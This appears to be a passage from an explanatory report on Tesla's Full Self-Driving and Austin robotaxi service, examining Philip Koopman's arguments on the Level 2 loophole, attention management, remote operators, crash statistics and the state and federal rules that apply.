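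The review had no visible effect on the classification. In August 2026 FSD was still a Level 2 system whose driver was responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla has replaced "beta" with "Supervised" in the American name. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla stopped using "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after Germany called the name misleading.

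### The Level 2 loophole

Koopman calls Tesla's approach the Level 2 loophole. Many state laws regulate vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. A company can therefore avoid these laws by declaring that a human supervisor is responsible, even if the car behaves like any other prototype. This also makes the supervisor the obvious person to blame for a crash.

In November 2021, Koopman proposed that regulators stop relying on SAE levels. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) separates production automation, in the style of cruise control, from test platforms, which would have to follow J3018. The October version it replaced, *(Obsolete article) Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing* (2021), gives more detailed criteria. A car is a test platform if its driver must compensate for hazardous behaviour in ways that take more than ordinary driving skill, including staying more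 vigilant than the car's monitoring system can reasonably enforce. Strong evidence would be a "beta" label, a warning that the software is unsafe without exceptional care, or a pattern of blaming drivers for failing to catch its errors.

Anyone should be able to supervise a production car after a basic introduction, which the car would require every new driver to complete, including renters and the owner's friends. If such cars crashed or broke traffic rules more often than conventional ones, regulators would presume a design defect.

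J3018 excludes Level 2, so a regulator who accepts a company's Level 2 label has no reason to apply the standard. Koopman would avoid this problem by ignoring the label and looking at what the car demands of its driver. But people could disagree about what counts as "more than ordinary skill", and a company can easily remove the word "beta".

Koopman's later proposals use a criterion that is easier to check. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes defining Level 2+ as a Level 2 feature that can also take the car from one road to another at a junction or interchange, and regulating it alongside Level 3. But this definition sorts cars by what they can do, not how mature they are. In 2021, Koopman had rejected regulating every Level 2 car as highly automated because that would treat a finished product like an experiment. The 2024 proposal would do the same to any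 finished product that meets the Level 2+ definition.

Requiring professional testers would be expensive for a company that relies on its customers to do the testing. If 2,000 owners each drive 10,000 miles a year at an average of 25 mph, replacing them would take 800,000 hours of work, or $32 million a year at an assumed cost of $40 an hour. The two-person crews that SAE recommended in 2019 would double that. Tesla could probably afford it at this scale. However, it has said that unsupervised use depends on reliability demonstrated over "billions of miles of experience". On the same assumptions, each billion miles would cost $1.6 billion with one professional driver and $3.2 billion with two. A company could reduce the cost by running new software in shadow mode, in which it makes decisions without controlling the car, but the company could not observe how traffic would have responded to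 those decisions.

The benefit is harder to estimate. Videos show FSD beta cars driving dangerously, including turning into oncoming traffic, but they do not provide a crash rate. Koopman complained in 2022 that federal regulators collected reports of some crashes without the mileage needed to calculate one. The lack of mileage data undermines claims that these systems are safer than ordinary driving, but it also prevents anyone from showing how much riskier Tesla's owners were than trained testers.

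### Ordinary drivers as supervisors

Koopman's most recent full statement on lay supervisors is *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, which he wrote no earlier than April 2026. It gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and runs the next. The example applies more strongly to owners than to safety drivers, who have training and an employer watching them. Owners who use FSD for 95 per cent of their trips learn from repeated use to expect it to work.

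Koopman thinks supervisors should have to handle only limitations they can readily understand. A driver warned that a car "might not detect all traffic lights" still does not know what to look for. He thinks a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they are responsible for stopping. Where a limit is a matter of degree, such as how thick the fog is or how worn the lane markings are, the car should detect it and hand over control in an orderly way. Misbehaviours that an ordinary driver cannot correct should count as design defects, regardless of what is written in the manual.

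He also wants driver monitoring to become attention management, in which the system helps the driver stay engaged throughout the trip and refuses to operate if they do not. A drive can go from normal to fatal within seconds, while someone who has stopped paying attention may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening, so an alert that arrives with the emergency is too late. If attention lapses, the system should warn the driver, move to a safer way of driving such as a lower speed, and stop somewhere safe if the driver still does not respond. It should also detect drunkenness and foreseeable tricks, such as holding a phone above the steering wheel to appear to be watching the road.

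The evidence from cars already on sale is discouraging. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving while a camera checks where the driver is looking. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. CBT News reported that neither driver tried to brake and that the agency criticized BlueCruise for failing to ensure that they were attentive. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to focus on phones or infotainment screens, according to the Associated Press's *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026).

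Tesla's monitoring also appears to have lapses. A 22-year-old whose car hit a California patrol vehicle told authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

These cases show that monitoring can fail, but not how often, because crash investigators do not see the drivers whom an alert brought back in time. The test-track drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and still expected the car to handle it point to a deeper problem, one that better cameras would not have fixed. Koopman wrote in 2024 that he doubted monitoring could ensure quick reactions after hours of monotony. His response is attention management. In MIT CTL's *Why Human-Aware Systems Can be the Future of Safer Driving* (2026), Pnina Gershon of MIT argues for a similar approach, a layered system that senses risk and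 helps the driver stay engaged. Neither approach has yet been shown to prevent crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

The main drawback of strict attention management for carmakers may be that it makes their product less appealing. Many cars already have the necessary cameras, but people buy driver-assistance features for convenience, and a system that repeatedly prompts drivers to pay attention and sometimes slows or stops the car is less convenient. A manufacturer that adopted strict attention management on its own could lose customers to one that did not, which is a good reason to require it by regulation. The NTSB has called for standardized performance requirements. To be useful, these would have to cover whether drivers intervene in time as well as where they look.

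## Robotaxi monitors, chase cars and remote supervisors, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in Model Y cars running a modified version of its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla staff, rather than owners, supervised the cars. Over the next seven months the company moved these supervisors between seats and then out of the car, and each move changed what they could do about a driving mistake.

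### From the passenger seat to a chase car

At the launch, a "safety monitor" rode in the front passenger seat, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). A person there can see the road but has no pedals and must lean across to reach the wheel. Koopman thought it was unclear how much control the monitors had. A stop button would help if the car were heading for a parked lorry, but would help less if it had swerved into an oncoming lane, where stopping would leave it in the path of traffic.

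From September, monitors sat in the driver's seat on trips that used highways, where they could steer and brake immediately if they were paying attention. Merat and Jamson found a 1.5-second delay in people supervising automation. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 44 metres in that time.

*Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) explains that in California the person stays in the driver's seat because Tesla's software counts as Level 2 there. In November 2025 a video from San Francisco showed a safety driver who appeared to be asleep, but one video cannot establish how common this is.

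In December 2025, Tesla ran cars in Austin with nobody inside, and on 22 January 2026 it began removing monitors from cars that carried passengers. Chase cars followed some of them. Someone in a chase car often cannot see what is in front of the robotaxi and can affect its driving only over a radio link, if at all. They can reach a stranded car quickly, but they could not have braked for a pedestrian like Elaine Herzberg.

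Tesla removed its monitors gradually, and by July 2026 it still had not driven higher-speed routes without supervision inside the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). On 3 September it started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater that lacks a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. Passengers cannot take over, so any human help has to come from elsewhere.

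Tesla also tests Cybercabs with drivers, who used manual controls in the cars seen in California in early 2026. Electrek counted eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened during driverless robotaxi service at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds, in trials with a test driver. Faster crashes hurt more people whoever is supervising, so this does not show that test drivers make the car more dangerous.

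### What Koopman asked before the launch

In *Tesla Robotaxi Deployment in Austin*, an essay of 9 June 2025, Koopman argued that for safety purposes a robotaxi service launches the first time the company takes the safety driver out of the car. He wrote that "there is no such thing as driver-out 'testing' when it comes to safety," because without a safety driver any driving mistake can cause a crash, whatever the company calls the trip.

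California recognises driverless testing as a legal category. By June 2025 it had authorised 30 operators to test with a safety driver and six to test without one, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. Koopman's claim, however, is about risk. In the terms of his 2019 paper, removing the driver raises the miss rate to 100 per cent for every failure that develops faster than a remote person can act. A company can still limit the danger by driving slowly on a few easy streets, and Koopman agrees that staying below 20 mph helps. But those limits protect the public equally well whether the company calls the trips testing or a commercial service.

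He had several questions about Tesla's remote assistants:

- Do they ever steer the car? If so, they are remote drivers, and sooner or later the connection will lag or drop at the wrong moment.
- Must they watch continuously? An assistant who waits for the car to ask for help does much the same job as at other American robotaxi companies. One who has to notice what the car has missed is supervising it.
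- How many cars will each person eventually handle, and what happens when two need help at once?
- Where are they? Distance can add delay, and assistants outside Texas or the United States could complicate legal responsibility after a crash.

Whether someone watches the car continuously matters most in an emergency. Koopman writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that one of the problems a robotaxi has to solve is knowing when it does not know what to do. Uber's car in Tempe recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, so a remote assistant waiting for the car to call could not have helped her.

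Some answers came in 2026, after Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies. According to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*, Tesla replied that its remote operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a stuck car, but not take over from one that is making a mistake at 40 mph.

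The speed limit is a sensible precaution. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, which Tesla did not. In 300 milliseconds a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 6 metres at 45 mph, and it travels further while a person takes in the scene and responds.

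Several companies told Markey that when the connection fails or slows too much, their cars go into a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help. Koopman had warned that paying for two mobile networks is not enough protection, because two carriers may share a tower or a cable, so a single fault can cut off both.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate what share of interventions go wrong.

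### The Austin crash reports

Koopman expected that a fleet of 10 or 20 robotaxis would have "no loss events at all" in 2025, even if it drove only as well as an average human. He started from the US road death rate of about one per 100 million miles, a distance far greater than so few cars could cover. He added that an injury that year would be a sign of a big safety problem. On launch day he wrote that he wanted to see boring rides, and three days later he complained about how little Tesla had disclosed.

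Tesla reported ten crashes for 2025. Two caused minor injuries, both in July, within about six weeks of the launch. In one, a remote operator drove a stopped car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In the other, an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi that was creeping forward in a turning lane, and the monitor later sought medical attention.

The expectation of no loss events was too strict if it included minor crashes. The fleet had covered about 700,000 miles by the end of November. At one crash per 500,000 miles, average drivers would have had 1.4 crashes over that distance, with about a one in four chance of having none. Ten crashes is still far more than 1.4, though the two figures cover different kinds of crash.

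The best-known estimate covers a slightly longer period. In the Fortune article *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles. The mileage was extrapolated to mid-January 2026 from the 700,000 paid miles reached by November. The 14 crashes include some with no passengers on board, so if "paid" excludes miles driven empty, the estimate understates the mileage and overstates the crash rate.

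Gioino compared this with two figures for human drivers. The average in Tesla's own safety report is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. An estimate attributed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, is one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' rate more than eight times as high. But companies must report robotaxi scrapes that a human driver might never mention to the police, and one of the 14 was a car backing into a pole at 1 mph.

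Tesla, unlike its competitors, had withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information. It released them in May 2026, and they help to show who hit whom. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces every description through March 2026. Other road users hit the robotaxi in eight of the 17 crashes, and a dog ran into it in one. In the other eight, the robotaxi hit something, such as a chain, a trailer hitch or a parked tow truck, and a remote operator was driving in two of those. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, concluded that most of the crashes were not the automation's fault.

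Koopman does not think that settles the matter. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he proposes asking whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash. A robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little about an SUV that rolls into it from behind. The car that crept forward in the turning lane is harder to judge, because its hesitant driving may have helped cause the collision.

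Newer federal data cover cars without monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes of driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, and 19 crashes of cars with monitors since July 2025. The ranges below account only for chance and assume that crashes occur independently at a steady rate.

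| Operation | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The driverless cars crashed less often per mile, but the ranges overlap. Tesla also changed its software and routes over the period, and presumably removed monitors first where it trusted the cars most, so the table does not show whether the monitors prevented crashes. Motorhead is right that the monthly count rose, from three in each of May, June and July to nine in August and six in September, and one of the driverless crashes put someone in hospital.

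The remote operators who back up the robotaxis caused some of the damage. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, two of them before Tesla went driverless. TechCrunch first reported those two, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In both, a monitor inside the car asked for help, and the remote operator who took over hit an obstacle. In a third, in Houston in May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

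Electrek observed that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but successful interventions would not appear in crash reports. The five cases do show that a remote operator can create a hazard while rescuing a car that had safely stopped. A safety case would need to account for those errors too, as the 2019 paper did for supervisors who respond to a failure in the wrong way.

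### Supervisors outside the car

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says its remote staff advise the car and never drive it. It has a tool for moving a stuck vehicle at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, compares the arrangement to air traffic control because staff help with ambiguous situations while the automation keeps steering.

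Koopman accepts that nobody is steering Waymo's cars from overseas, but he thinks the word "assistant" hides part of the job. *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* gives the example of a person who makes a driving decision by judging whether a traffic light is red or whether the car may pass a stopped school bus. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject a bad suggestion, but in this case it did not.

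Companies have a financial reason to move supervisors out of the car. Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety driver can supervise only one vehicle, whereas a remote operator might oversee several. Someone dividing their attention equally among ten cars would watch each for six seconds in every minute. The emergency in Tempe lasted 5.6 seconds from the first radar detection to the impact.

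Koopman argues that remote supervision could also extend the Level 2 loophole. A manufacturer could put one person in charge of ten cars without steering wheels, say that person supervises them continuously, and call the cars Level 2. To close the gap, he proposes that any vehicle whose motion can be controlled directly or indirectly through a remote connection be regulated as an autonomous vehicle. A car sold as a robotaxi, with no driver or controls inside, would then count as a robotaxi even if a remote supervisor had a steering wheel.

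His rule would stop a company from choosing which regulations apply to it by choosing a label. As worded, it might also cover ordinary cars that owners can move out of tight parking spaces with a phone, so it would need an exception for such features. The remote version of the loophole is more a warning than a description of what Tesla does in Austin, where the company reports its crashes as those of an automated driving system, including the ones in which a remote operator was driving. Tesla relies on Level 2 status in California, where the supervisor is in the car.

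### What the rules require

Texas had few controls when the service opened. A state law that took effect on 1 September 2025 requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it removes the driver. It also makes the owner or authorization holder responsible for traffic violations, whereas the previous law had made the computer responsible. Koopman welcomed the law as the beginning of the end of a "Wild West situation". But the authorization requirement applies only to removing the driver, so it does not make a company show that the drivers it keeps are attentive.

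California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. As of November 2026, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could offer paid driverless rides there, but Tesla could not. The state requires background checks for safety drivers. Koopman told Scienceline that the state did not require them for remote operators, who are "not regulated as drivers, but they can cause crashes".

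Federal law still does not require a safety case for testing, and no federal standards cover remote assistance. NHTSA does require companies to report crashes, which is how the Austin record became public. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal equipment standards. On the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified a car without conventional controls (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Bode (2026), drawing on Ars Technica's reporting, contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which had obtained a federal exemption.

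That inquiry concerns equipment and certification, so even a favourable result would not show that the Cybercab drives safely. A separate petition is more relevant because it alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, citing three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, according to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

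### Waymo's record and Koopman's reply

Waymo, which tested with safety drivers before removing them, is the best evidence that a company can get through supervised testing and produce a safer car. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covers several hundred times the mileage behind the early estimates for Tesla in Austin.

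Koopman gives several reasons for caution in his 2026 guide to the limits of robotaxi safety claims. The software keeps changing, so miles driven on older versions may be poor evidence of how safe the current one is. Baselines for human drivers are uncertain, particularly those that use data from the Covid years. Companies can choose which results to publish, and safety studies often ignore the role of remote staff. A robotaxi that stops suddenly may cause a crash between other vehicles that never appears in its own record.

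He also objects that robotaxis drive many miles empty, with nobody inside to injure. This matters, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Assuming that half of Waymo's miles were empty and that an empty car could never be in an injury crash would clearly overstate the effect. Even so, doubling Waymo's injury-crash rate to correct for this would still leave it 64 per cent below the human rate.

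His caution about deaths is better founded. Human drivers averaging one death per 100 million miles would be expected to have about 2.7 fatal crashes in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the data would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.1 per 100 million, roughly the human average. Koopman has also called Waymo's claims overstated and said that, even if true, they would not apply to other companies. It is hard to dispute that they would not apply to Tesla, which uses different sensors, software and remote operations.

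These objections are about deployment, so they do not weaken Koopman's case for checking on safety drivers. Waymo's driverless miles do not weaken it either, since no safety driver was present. Assessing Waymo's testing would require knowing how often its safety drivers missed a failure before the company removed them from its cars.

Waymo and Zoox still employ test drivers. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured some of these drivers, occasionally keeping them off work for months. Koopman would class such braking as a misbehaviour.
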